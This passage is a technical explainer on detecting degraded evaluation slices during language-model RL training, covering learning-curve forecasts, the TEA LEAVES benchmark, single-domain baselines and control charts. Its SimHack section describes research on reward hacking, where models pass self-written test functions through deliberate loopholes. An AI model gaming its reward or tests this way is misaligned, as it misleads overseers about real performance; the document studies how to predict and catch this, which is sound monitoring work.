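To test prediction directly, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some code. They fitted both forms to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts predicted scores well for mathematics and for the average over five benchmarks, but less reliably for coding and planning. The mathematics run followed the log-linear forecast more closely, whereas the mixed run leveled off, as the sigmoid predicted on most benchmarks. Before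 step 200, the two forms were often almost indistinguishable.

The fitted ceilings for single benchmarks could be very unstable. In the mixed run, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in training steps. The score at step 200 was 0.367, so the maximum further gain was either 0.12 or 0.01, depending on the unit of compute. Slices are more like single benchmarks than like the average, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a good fit to the average doesn't show that each benchmark is predictable.

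### The forecast in situations A to E

The table assumes that each slice's forecast is correct. For comparison, the fourth column gives every slice the forecast for the aggregate, 0.60.

| Situation | Slice's own forecast | Residual | Residual with aggregate's forecast | Result with own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: healthy slice | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | correctly no alarm |
| B: degraded slice | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.08 | correct alarm |
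| C: judge inflation | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | missed |
| D: whole run lags | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.08 | correct alarm |
| E: slow but healthy slice | 0.52 | 0.00 | −0.08 | correctly no alarm |

A correct forecast for the slice itself separates B from E. It also catches D, because the forecast depends on the slice's own earlier scores and doesn't fall when the other slices do. Khatri and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they extended a run with an older recipe. The run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of the model's answers hit the length limit, and its scores departed from the curve.

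C goes unnoticed because the judged reward matches its forecast exactly. A second curve, fitted to early scores from an accurate frozen judge, would reveal the loss.

### Choosing the fitting window and freezing the fit

The start of the fitting window matters most in unstable runs, where early scores may level off too soon or depart from the curve. It mattered little in the largest ScaleRL run, where fits starting at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours and ending at 50,000 all gave a ceiling of 0.645. The 1,500 GPU-hour cutoff is a rule of thumb for these runs, and other training setups would need their own.

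Choosing where to end the window is harder. A later end gives a better estimate of the ceiling, especially once the slice has passed its midpoint, but it leaves the slice without a reliable forecast for longer and gives any drift more time to enter the data. An engineer can hold back the last part of the window to check the fit before relying on it. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted its curves to an average of 71% of each run's scores and checked them against the rest.

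After the check, the engineer should freeze the parameters, since continual refitting can build a decline into the forecast. A frozen forecast applies only while the training setup stays the same. In ScaleRL, raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours and the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. After such a change, the old curve would make a healthy run look badly delayed.

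Freezing doesn't help if the drift began inside the window. Suppose the slice in the worked example should approach 0.70, but a fault present from the start reduces all its gains by a fifth. Its scores then follow a perfect sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.62, and the residual is zero at every later check. The forecast at C = 3,000 is 0.54, which matches the slice's score but is 0.06 below where the slice should be.

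A fault that begins late in the window may be easier to spot because the last scores fit the curve poorly. But *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* fits its curves with a procedure that detects outliers and limits the influence of the worst-fitting points. This protects the forecast from noise and perhaps from a short decline, but it could also hide the first sign of damage unless the engineer checks those points. A fault present from the start doesn't cause a poor fit late in the window, so detecting it requires a curve from outside the slice's own history, such as one from comparable healthy runs.

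## Forecasting from other runs: TEA LEAVES, SimHack and single-domain comparison runs

An engineer could get a slice's expected score from other runs by giving past runs to a forecasting model, simulating the new run with rules learned from earlier ones, or training a separate model on the slice's domain alone. Researchers have tried all three, though not to monitor slices.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

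*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEA LEAVES, a benchmark built from 682 real training runs: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that developers had posted online. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 language models and several programs that use only the curve. The best of those programs in the main comparison was LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves.

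The simplest forecast repeats the last observed value. For each run, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecaster's average error by the error of this simple forecast, then take the geometric mean of the ratios across runs. The skill score is 1 minus that mean, so 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast. This score can differ from the share of total error removed. In Zhao and colleagues' example, two runs have ratios of 0.25 and 1.5, so the geometric mean is 0.61 and the skill is 0.39, but the summed error falls by only 12.5%.

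| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Runs posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning are smooth, and a curve fitter forecasts them almost as well as the best language models do. Reward curves are so noisy that it is hard to forecast them better than by repeating the last value. Reading the settings, description and code raised Claude Opus 5's forecasting skill on reward curves from 0.33 to 0.43.

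Most of the drop on the runs posted online came from sparse, noisy logs. A typical stretch covering 2% of such a run had 7 logged points, compared with 59 in the main sets. On the reinforcement learning runs posted online, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as a forecast that repeats the last value. A slice scored at thirty checkpoints has only six scores in the first fifth of the run, so it probably resembles the sparsely logged runs more than the densely logged ones.

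### What the skill score means for a slice

Suppose that repeating the last value gives an average error of 0.08 on a slice. The better forecaster, with a skill of 0.43, would then have an average error of about 0.046, and LC-PFN, with a skill of 0.13, about 0.070. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviations are about 0.057 and 0.087, so a shortfall of 0.08 is only 1.4 standard deviations with the better forecaster and 0.9 with LC-PFN. An alarm set at two standard deviations would need a shortfall of 0.11 with the better forecaster and 0.17 with LC-PFN.

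Some forecasters improve when they see more of the run. On 90 reward-curve questions, LC-PFN's error relative to the last value fell from 0.83 with 20% of the run visible to 0.59 with 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve, with relative errors of 0.68 and 0.69. Leaving out the earliest part of the curve, as Khatri and colleagues did for ScaleRL, lowered the relative error of an average of simple curve fits from 1.37 to 0.80.

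Each forecast also included a range meant to contain 80% of later scores. On reward curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's ranges contained 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's only 69%. Gemini overpredicted further improvement. In about half of its forecasts, the predicted path went outside the range of rewards the run reached, and its skill on reward curves was −0.15. Using such optimistic forecasts as a monitoring baseline makes healthy slices look degraded.

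Even a perfectly calibrated 80% range is too narrow to use for alarms. A healthy slice would fall below the range in 10% of checks, so checking twenty slices at the last 24 of thirty checkpoints would produce about 48 false alarms. The engineer needs a lower alarm line, and TEA LEAVES doesn't test how accurately forecasters can place one.

### Warning of a failure in advance

Zhao and colleagues also collected 100 runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and matched each with two healthy runs. They showed each forecaster a window of the curve that ended before the failure. When the window ended 2% of the training budget before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. At 10% before the failure, Claude Opus 5 did so 61% of the time and GPT-5.6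 Sol 67%. LC-PFN performed at chance throughout.

In a more realistic test, monitors checked each run up to four times and were allowed false alarms on one healthy run in five. The language models caught 22% to 36% of the failures. Boosted decision trees, a standard classifier, used statistics of the curve and caught 41%. A simple threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but the researchers had used KL divergence to define 38 of the failures. None of these monitors is reliable, and the permitted false alarm rate is high enough that twenty healthy slices would produce about four false alarms per run.

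These tests required a warning before anything had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues used LC-PFN as a monitor by taking the largest decline it forecast over the next 10% of the run. A slice monitor has an easier task because it compares an earlier forecast with the score later observed. Nobody has measured how quickly that comparison would detect a decline in these runs.

### What related runs add

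A database of past runs can improve a forecast if it contains similar ones. When Zhao and colleagues added the complete curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast error fell by 39%. Adding three random runs reduced it by only 3%, which could be chance. The researchers measured this on loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, not on rewards.

Other results suggest that past runs help less with rewards. A forecast based on the average shape of past reward curves had a skill of 0.06, indistinguishable from repeating the last value. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to forecast from public runs. Its skill on reward curves fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as they added runs, though a model they trained later reached 0.22 on a separate set. Reward scales differ between projects, which may partly explain the poor forecasts. A laboratory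 that scores its own slices with one judge and one rubric would avoid this difference in scales.

Language models can also forecast from information that isn't in the curve yet. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the run. After reading a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. An engineer who changes the settings partway through a run could use such an estimate to adjust the expected trajectory, but this test also covered only loss curves.

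### Simulating the start of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a run began, when it would take over. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In most runs, a model could write its own test function and earn as much by passing it as by solving the problem. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

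Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't represent the model's weights. Its state is a set of three probabilities for every training prompt: that the next answer is correct, a hack or something else. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. SimHack selects the prompts scheduled for that step and draws answers from their probabilities.
2. It compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt, as the real training algorithm does.
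3. It uses the results to change the probabilities for all prompts, since a hack learned on one problem can spread to others.

The update works on log-odds relative to the "something else" category. If Δ is the change since the start in the log-odds of a hack, then without a smoothing term that SimHack also uses,

Δ(t + 1) = Δ(t) + η[a(t)Δ(t) + b(t)]

Here η follows the learning rate, a(t) amplifies or dampens the existing change, and b(t) adds a new one. Both depend on the sampled answers through parameters that SimHack learns from earlier runs. The log-odds of a correct answer follow the same rule.

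Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are correct and 2% are hacks. If the log-odds of a hack rise by 2 and the relative odds of the other answers stay the same, hacks make up 13% of answers. After another rise of 2, they make up 53%. When this growth starts depends partly on luck. If the model samples 16 answers at the initial 2% rate, there is a 72% chance that none of them is a hack, which would leave training no hack to reinforce.

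Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight other training recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the prompt order and settings such as the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they split ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. That prediction was off by 23.5%.

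One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero for both methods. Most of its runs probably never reached onset, and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The comparison makes real runs look less useful than they are. Both groups come from the same ten runs, so if one group's average is above the average of all ten, the other's must be below it. With means instead of medians, a forecast equal to the average of all ten runs would have half the error of the five-run forecast, or about 11.8%. SimHack therefore did about as well as this test can show, and it used little compute. Its ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

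### How much identical runs differ

The 23.5% is the typical disagreement between two groups of runs with the same recipe. A single new run would usually differ from a five-run reference by more, since it hasn't been averaged with others. If a drift began at step 200 in five earlier runs, an engineer who hadn't seen it by step 250 of a new run would have little reason to think it wasn't coming.

The same problem affects scores. Let s be the standard deviation of a slice's score across healthy runs with the same recipe, including sampling noise. The difference between a new run and the average of n earlier runs then has a standard deviation of

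s × √(1 + 1/n)

If identical runs really differ by 0.04 and the sampling noise is 0.028 as in the earlier example, s is about 0.05.

| Earlier runs in the reference | Standard deviation of the residual | A shortfall of 0.08, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 1.6 |
| unlimited | 0.050 | 1.6 |

Adding more earlier runs soon stops helping, because they can't reduce the new run's own variation. With few runs, the engineer also has to estimate s from very little data. If s is estimated from five runs, the alarm line has to be 2.9 standard deviations away, instead of 2, for a healthy slice to cross it in 2.3% of checks. A slice would then cross the line only at a shortfall of about 0.16, twice the degradation in situation B.

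Some of the variation comes from timing. Suppose a slice follows a sigmoid from 0.30 toward 0.70 with an exponent of 2. If it takes 30% more compute than usual to reach its midpoint, its score is 0.05 below the reference at the usual midpoint but only 0.02 below it at three times that compute. The gap caused by a delay shrinks as training continues, so a residual that stays the same or grows is stronger evidence of degradation.

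Runs that differ only in their random seed don't always vary this much. In one of Zhao and colleagues' controlled experiments, the final losses of such runs had a standard deviation of 0.006. An engineer can infer little about the variation in one quantity from the variation in another, and so has to measure it for each slice.

### A model trained on one domain as the yardstick

A single-domain run provides a different kind of reference, an estimate of what the model could achieve without competition from other tasks. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, code, chat and instruction following, then on all four together. The joint run fell clearly behind the single-domain runs in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and less so in code. They published the curves but not the exact gaps.

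*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge which of two answers is better. The table shows the model's accuracy on one benchmark, in percent.

| Domain | Before training | Joint training | Trained on this domain alone | Joint minus before | Joint minus alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 85.1 | 93.9 | 96.1 | +8.8 | −2.2 |
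| Mathematics | 60.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 | +2.8 | −2.5 |
| Code | 50.2 | 53.7 | 56.4 | +3.5 | −2.7 |

Joint training improved every domain but left each one 2 to 3 points below its comparison score. An engineer who treated every negative residual as degradation would flag all three domains, although none had got worse.

The gap measures interference, which arises because all domains change the same weights. To a first approximation, one joint update changes the loss of domain e by

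−η[λₑ|gₑ|² + Σ λ_d (gₑ · g_d)]

where η is the step size, g is a domain's gradient, λ is its weight in training, and the sum covers the other domains. The first term always lowers the loss. The sum can lower it further or raise it, depending on whether the other domains' gradients point in a similar or an opposing direction.

However, gradients at a single point aren't a reliable guide to the damage. In 32 trials, Lin and colleagues made one update on mathematics and then one on chat, and measured how much the chat update harmed mathematics. The harm had a correlation of −0.19 with a measure of conflict between the gradients, and 0.40 with how strongly the chat update reversed the mathematics update's effects on the model's outputs.

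Some of the gap may come from unequal amounts of practice. If four domains share each batch equally, a joint run has trained on as many mathematics prompts by step 400 as a mathematics-only run has by step 100. Comparing the two runs at the same step would therefore make joint training look worse. A fairer comparison matches the runs by the number of prompts they have trained on from the slice's domain. However, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that changing the shares didn't remove the gap. Models trained on mathematics and chat together stayed behind the best specialists whether the mix was balanced or 9 to 1 in either direction.

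The accuracy gap between a mixed run and a single-domain run also depends on which domains share the mixed run. In another experiment by Su and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics was 86.6% before training and 96.4% after training on mathematics alone. It was 94.0% when the training data also included code, and 92.6% when safety was added as well. An engineer who adds a domain therefore can't assume that the old gap is still normal.

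A single-domain run isn't an upper limit either. Su and colleagues also trained one model to imitate the three specialists, and it scored 78.6% on safety, compared with 76.4% for the safety specialist. When other domains help a slice, the single-domain score is too low a baseline and can hide a real loss.

To find degradation, an engineer has to track changes in the gap or in the slice itself. A gap that stays at 0.05 is probably what the slice loses from joint training, but one that widens from 0.05 to 0.13 needs an explanation. Sometimes a fixed baseline is enough to reveal a loss. When Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on all four domains, its code score fell from 0.331 to 0.260 while the average over the domains rose slightly, from 0.428 to 0.430. In their 8-billion-parameter model, all four domains improved.

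### When earlier runs had the same fault

The table gives the slice's residual in the running example against three references: healthy earlier runs, earlier runs with the same fault, and a single-domain run. The residuals don't include variation between runs, and they are based on the assumption that joint training makes every slice worse by 0.05.

| Situation | Healthy earlier runs | Earlier runs with the same fault | Single-domain run |
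|---|---|---|---|
| A: healthy slice | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| B: degraded slice | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| C: judge inflation | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| D: whole run lags | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| E: slow but healthy slice | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Comparison with healthy earlier runs separates slices B and D from the healthy ones, as does a correct forecast from the slice's own curve. If the earlier runs had the same fault, the reference includes that fault and every residual is zero.

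If only a share p of the earlier runs was degraded by 0.08, their average gives a residual of −0.08 × (1 − p) in situation B. With two degraded runs out of five, the residual is −0.048. Using the median instead would give −0.08 with two degraded runs and zero with three.

The most useful earlier runs are also the most likely to share a fault with the run being forecast. On loss curves, a forecast from the five past runs with the most similar early curves had a skill of 0.85 when its data included other runs from the same experiment, and 0.57 without them. Runs from the same experiment often use the same data, code and scoring, so they can share the same mistakes. Adding more of them would make the reference more precise but wouldn't correct those mistakes.

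Deng and colleagues' programming tasks show how badly a reference built from runs that hacked could mislead. An answer earned 0.5 points if the code ran and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check. Suppose all the code in the earlier runs worked well enough to earn the 0.5 points, 20% of answers were correct and another 60% passed through the loophole. The average reward would be 2.9. A new run that solved 50% of the problems without using the loophole would earn 2.0 and appear far behind, while a run that hacked as much as the earlier ones would match the reference. SimHack avoids this problem because it learns from labels that separate hacks from correct answers, not from the reward alone.

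An engineer therefore can't select healthy reference runs by their reward curves. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, for example, would have looked healthy. Before adding an earlier run to the reference, the engineer should check its saved answers with hidden tests, human labels or a judge not used in training.

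## References that keep updating: how control charts on forecast errors lose a shift

Earlier runs can share a fault with the new run, and a forecast frozen early in training can be wrong. An engineer can avoid relying on either by recalculating the expected score at every checkpoint from the slice's own recent scores. Errors in this rolling reference soon disappear, but the reference also follows any real decline, which hides much of it. Quality engineers in factories have faced this problem for decades, and statisticians have worked out how much of a fault remains visible.

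### From measurements to forecast errors

A control chart plots successive measurements of a process, such as the temperature of a chemical tank, and raises an alarm when one falls outside set limits. The classic charts assume that the readings of a healthy process vary independently around a constant mean. But a tank that is slightly too warm now will probably still be too warm a minute later. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, explain that this happens when sensors take readings faster than the process recovers from a disturbance. False alarm rates calculated for independent readings don't apply to such data.

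In *Time-Series Modeling for Statistical Process Control*, Alwan and Roberts (1988) proposed fitting a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and charting the forecast errors instead of the readings. If the model is right, the errors of a healthy process are independent, and the usual control limits work again. They called this the special-cause chart and paired it with a common-cause chart, which shows the model's fitted values.

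### A shift that shows up once

The simplest such model is the first-order autoregressive process, in which part of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next reading:

Y(t) − μ = φ[Y(t − 1) − μ] + noise

The best forecast of the reading Y(t) is μ + φ[Y(t − 1) − μ], where μ is the mean and φ is the share of the previous reading's deviation from the mean that carries over.

Suppose a fault suddenly shifts every reading by δ. The forecast for the first shifted reading uses the last healthy one, so the average error is δ. The next forecast uses a shifted reading and has therefore already moved by φδ. From then on, the average error is

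δ − φδ = δ(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.95, a drop of 0.08 would produce one error of −0.08 and then errors of only −0.004, even though the fault is still as large. Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, call this forecast recovery. It is a form of absorption, since the reference adjusts to the shift it should help detect.

Dyer and colleagues measured the effect on twelve simulated processes. Two were autoregressive, two were moving-average (part of the last reading's noise carries over), and eight combined both. They tested shifts of one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast error, with 10,000 runs for each process and shift size. One chart raised an alarm on any single large error, another used a weighted average of recent errors, and a third combined both rules. All three averaged 300 readings between false alarms.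 The table gives the average number of readings from a shift of one standard deviation to the alarm.

| Process | Share of the shift left in the errors | Single-error chart | Averaging chart | Combined chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly independent | about 95% | 42 | 9 | 12 |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.475 | 53% | 119 | 21 | 29 |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.95 | 5% | 290 | 194 | 242 |
| Mixed, φ = 0.95, slow recovery | falls slowly to 50% | 115 | 15 | 21 |

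For the autoregressive process with φ = 0.95, the single-error chart took 290 readings to detect the shift, almost as many as the 300 it takes to raise a false alarm. It detected the shift at the first reading in 2.5% of runs. Each of the next six readings added only about 0.3 percentage points, which is the false alarm rate.

Forecast recovery explains only part of the delay. The readings of this process vary 3.2 times as much as its forecast errors, so a shift of this size would also be hard to see in the raw readings. The delay also depends on how quickly the forecasts recover. The mixed process and the one with φ = 0.475 both end up with about half the shift in their errors, but the averaging chart detected the shift faster on the mixed process because that process's errors took more than 30 readings to shrink that far.

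### How a running average absorbs a fault

A common rolling reference for a slice is the exponentially weighted average. After each score, the engineer updates it by the rule

new reference = (1 − λ) × old reference + λ × latest score

where λ is the weight of the latest score. With λ = 0.1, the reference moves a tenth of the way toward each new score.

If a slice that had been level suddenly changes by δ, the first residual is δ. The update then closes a share λ of the gap, leaving δ(1 − λ). Each further update leaves the same fraction of what remained, so after k updates the residual is

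δ(1 − λ)^k

For a drop of 0.08 and λ = 0.1, the residual starts at −0.08 and shrinks to −0.028 after 10 updates and −0.008 after 22. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, gives an example of the same pattern in which practically nothing is left after 50 periods. The shift can therefore be caught only for a limited time.

A slow drift doesn't even have this window. Suppose a slice loses m at every step and the residual has reached size r. The update reduces it to (1 − λ)r, and the next step of drift adds m. The residual stops growing when these two effects balance:

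r = (1 − λ)r + m, so r = m/λ

With λ = 0.1 and m = 0.001, the slice has lost 0.10 after 100 steps, but the reference has fallen by 0.09, so the residual is only −0.01. After 500 steps the slice would have lost 0.50, but the residual would still be −0.01 because it depends on how fast the slice is falling, not how far it has fallen.

A smaller weight leaves more of the drift visible. With λ = 0.01, the residual is −0.063 after 100 steps and approaches −0.10. A smaller weight also reduces the effect of noise but makes the average lag further behind a trend, according to a University of Texas page on forecasting. In training, the average therefore also lags further behind the upward trend of a healthy slice.

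To follow healthy learning without this lag, an engineer might fit a straight line to recent scores and extend it to the next checkpoint. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, forecast simulated daily patient counts this way, refitting the line every day. But once a steady drift fills the window, the line has the same slope as the drift and the residual is zero. With a window of seven scores, the least-squares formula gives a residual that peaks at 1.4m, or 0.0014 in the example, and falls to zero by the seventh score of the drift.

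### When a CUSUM still detects the drift

The running total of a CUSUM climbs steadily only if m/λ is larger than the allowance, here half a standard error. With a standard error of 0.04, the allowance is 0.02, so a residual of 0.01 lowers the total by 0.01 per check on average. Only a run of unfavorable noise can then trigger an alarm. For the total to climb steadily, the slice would have to lose more than 0.002 per step, or 0.20 over 100 steps.

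Using more prompts reduces both the noise and the allowance. The next table uses average waiting times published by JMP, a maker of statistics software, for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. In this example, the engineer scores the slice at every training step, individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the residual has already reached 0.01, and the reference's noise is negligible.

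| Prompts per check | Standard error | Residual in standard errors | Average checks until alarm | Further loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 139 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 38 | 0.04 |
| 900 | 0.013 | 0.75 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 10.4 | 0.01 |

With 1,600 prompts, the CUSUM detects the drift quickly, but few teams could score that many prompts from one slice at every step. With 100, detection takes 139 checks, which is hard to distinguish from the 465 checks between false alarms. The first two waits are probably too short as well, because the calculation treats the residuals as independent. A high score raises the reference, which lowers the next few residuals and makes long runs of bad readings rarer.

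Reducing the allowance to zero would let every small residual count toward an alarm. But Fricker and colleagues point out that the engineer would then have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which would delay detection of the larger shifts that matter most.

The missing 0.09 can be recovered from the reference's own movement. Each update moves the reference by λ times the residual, so the residuals add up to the reference's total movement divided by λ. In the example they add up to −0.90, which corresponds to a fall of 0.09 in the reference. An engineer can therefore find the drift by plotting the reference, much as the common-cause chart plots fitted values. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* explores setting alarm limits on that chart too. But ordinary learning also moves the reference, so comparing it with its starting value amounts to using a smoothed fixed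 baseline.

Extra tests on the forecast errors can help detect a shift. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* (1995) uses an exponentially weighted average as the moving center line of a chart. It adds tracking signals, which test whether forecast errors stay mostly on one side of zero, and these improve detection in simulations. Larsen and colleagues instead search a moving window of errors for the pattern that a sudden shift would leave. In their simulations of autoregressive processes, this method detected shifts about as well as a properly tuned CUSUM and located the start of the shifts more reliably.

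Searching for the pattern can't make up for very fast absorption. Evidence for a sudden shift grows with the square root of the sum of the squared pattern. With λ = 0.1, the sum is

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3

If the errors are independent, the evidence for a shift of one standard error therefore never exceeds about 2.3 standard errors, however long the engineer waits.

### A gap between the reference and the present

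Health agencies face a similar problem when they look for outbreaks in daily patient counts. Before 2001, most of their statistical methods needed at least five years of past data. After the anthrax letters that year, agencies wanted tools they could set up quickly. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), includes methods that need only about a week of data.

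Two of these methods, C1 and C2, differ only in which days they use as the baseline. C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. C2 does the same but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline covers the period from nine to three days ago. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls these two days a guard band.

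Suppose daily counts average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the first two days of an outbreak bring 125 and 135 patients. On the first day both methods give 2.5, which is too low for an alarm. By the second day, the 125 has entered C1's baseline. If it replaces a count of 90, it raises the mean to 105 and the standard deviation to 12.6, so C1 gives only 2.4. C2's baseline still contains only days from before the outbreak, so C2 gives 3.5 and raises an alarm.

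*Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues at the CDC, 2005) tested C1 and C2 on 56,000 simulated series, each with six years of daily counts. C1 detected 60% of the outbreaks and C2 detected 71%. In the series without outbreaks, each method raised a false alarm on 2.8% of days, or about ten a year. C2's gap therefore improved detection without adding false alarms. A third method, C3, which adds up C2's results over three days, detected 82% of the outbreaks but raised about 17 false alarms a year.

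Fricker and colleagues set a stricter test, allowing each method an average of one false alarm per 100 days. In one scenario, normal counts averaged 90 with large seasonal swings, and outbreaks rose to a peak of 22.5 extra patients per day and then subsided. C1 and C2 caught only about 25% to 35% of these outbreaks. A CUSUM applied to forecasts from a line fitted to 56 days of data caught nearly 80% of the longest ones, which lasted 15 days. The advantage came partly from the longer baseline and partly from the CUSUM, since a single-reading rule applied to the same forecasts missed many more outbreaks.

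When the peak was 45 extra patients, C1 missed a larger share of the long outbreaks than of the short ones. A 15-day outbreak rose to that peak by 5.6 patients per day and a 3-day outbreak by 22.5, so the slower rise had more time to enter the baseline. The gap in C2 prevented much of this, although C2 also began to miss more of the longest outbreaks.

Estimating the standard deviation from recent days makes a slow rise even harder to detect. If counts rise by m per day throughout the baseline, today's count is 4m above C1's mean, and the baseline's standard deviation is 2.16m even without noise, so C1 gives 1.85 however steep the rise is. C2 gives 2.78 because its baseline is two days older. Both values are below the alarm threshold of 3. Someone monitoring a slice should therefore estimate the standard error from the variation between prompts, not from the spread of recent slice scores,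 which may already contain the drift.

### What each remedy costs

The next table compares four full or partial remedies with the basic running average and the fitted line. The slice would have stayed level without the fault, and every reference except the frozen one updates with one score per step.

| Reference | Residual after losing 0.001 per step for 100 steps | Residual 20 steps after a sudden drop of 0.08 |
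|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the fault | −0.100 | −0.080 |
| Running average, λ = 0.1 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Running average, λ = 0.1, 20-step gap | −0.030 | −0.080 |
| Running average, λ = 0.1, excluding suspect scores | about −0.010 | between −0.080 and −0.010 |
| Slow running average, λ = 0.01 | −0.063 | −0.065 |
| Line through the last seven scores | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Freezing the reference keeps the whole fault visible if the fault begins after the freeze, but it also preserves every error in the forecast. If a frozen sigmoid is too steep by 0.001 per step, a healthy slice will have a residual of −0.10 after 100 steps, the same as the drifting slice in the table. A running average of the residuals would reduce both to −0.01. The average can't remove the forecast error and keep the drift, because both produce the same residuals.

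A gap gives the engineer more time to notice a sudden drop, but after 20 steps the lower scores start to enter the reference, and the residual shrinks as it would without a gap. Against a slow drift of m per step, a gap of g steps adds only gm to the residual, here 0.02. It adds the same amount when a healthy slice rises at that rate. A slice that gains 0.001 per step has a normal residual of +0.03 instead of +0.01, so a drop has to exceed 0.03 before the residual turns negative. The engineer also has to wait longer for the first comparison.

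Excluding suspect periods works best for large, sudden faults. Suppose the engineer leaves out any score more than two standard errors below the reference. With a standard error of 0.04, a drop of 0.08 puts only about half of the new scores below that limit. The better half still enters the reference and pulls it down, which brings more of the later scores within the limit. During the slow drift, the average score is only a quarter of a standard error below the reference. The rule then excludes about 4% of scores, compared with 2.3% in a healthy slice, so the reference absorbs the drift almost as quickly as it would without the rule. If learning levels off sooner than a forecast predicted, the same rule can exclude the healthy scores that would have corrected the reference.

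Keeping a slow reference beside a fast one helps distinguish a sudden drop, which shows in both at first, from a slow drift, which shows mainly in the slow one. The second reference adds its own false alarms, unless thresholds are raised to prevent them. The slow reference also lags much further behind a slice that is still improving, so it works better on forecast residuals than on raw rewards. Health officials in Beijing combined references in a related way, according to *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China*. They ran C1, C2 and C3 together and used the warnings to decide when an influenza epidemic had begun.

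The length of the fitting window also involves a trade-off. By Fricker and colleagues' formula, a line fitted to seven scores has a forecast error 31% larger than the noise in a single score, while a line fitted to 56 has an error 4% larger. For simulated counts without weekday effects, they judged a window of 15 to 40 days to be best. A training run with thirty checkpoints would be half over by the time it had 15 scores and would finish before it had 40.

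### Updating the reference during training

Suppose every slice in the running example moved in a straight line from 0.50 to its later score over 100 steps. Against a running average of its own rewards with λ = 0.1, healthy slice A and slice C, which has judge inflation, both have a residual of +0.010. The degraded slice B, the lagging run D and the slow but healthy slice E all have residuals of +0.002. The reference raises no false alarm for E, but it misses all three faults.

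Subtracting a correct forecast before applying the running average would improve this only slightly. The slices in B and D fall behind their forecasts by 0.0008 per step, so their residuals are −0.008 after the running average, compared with −0.08 against the forecast. The residual in C stays at zero.

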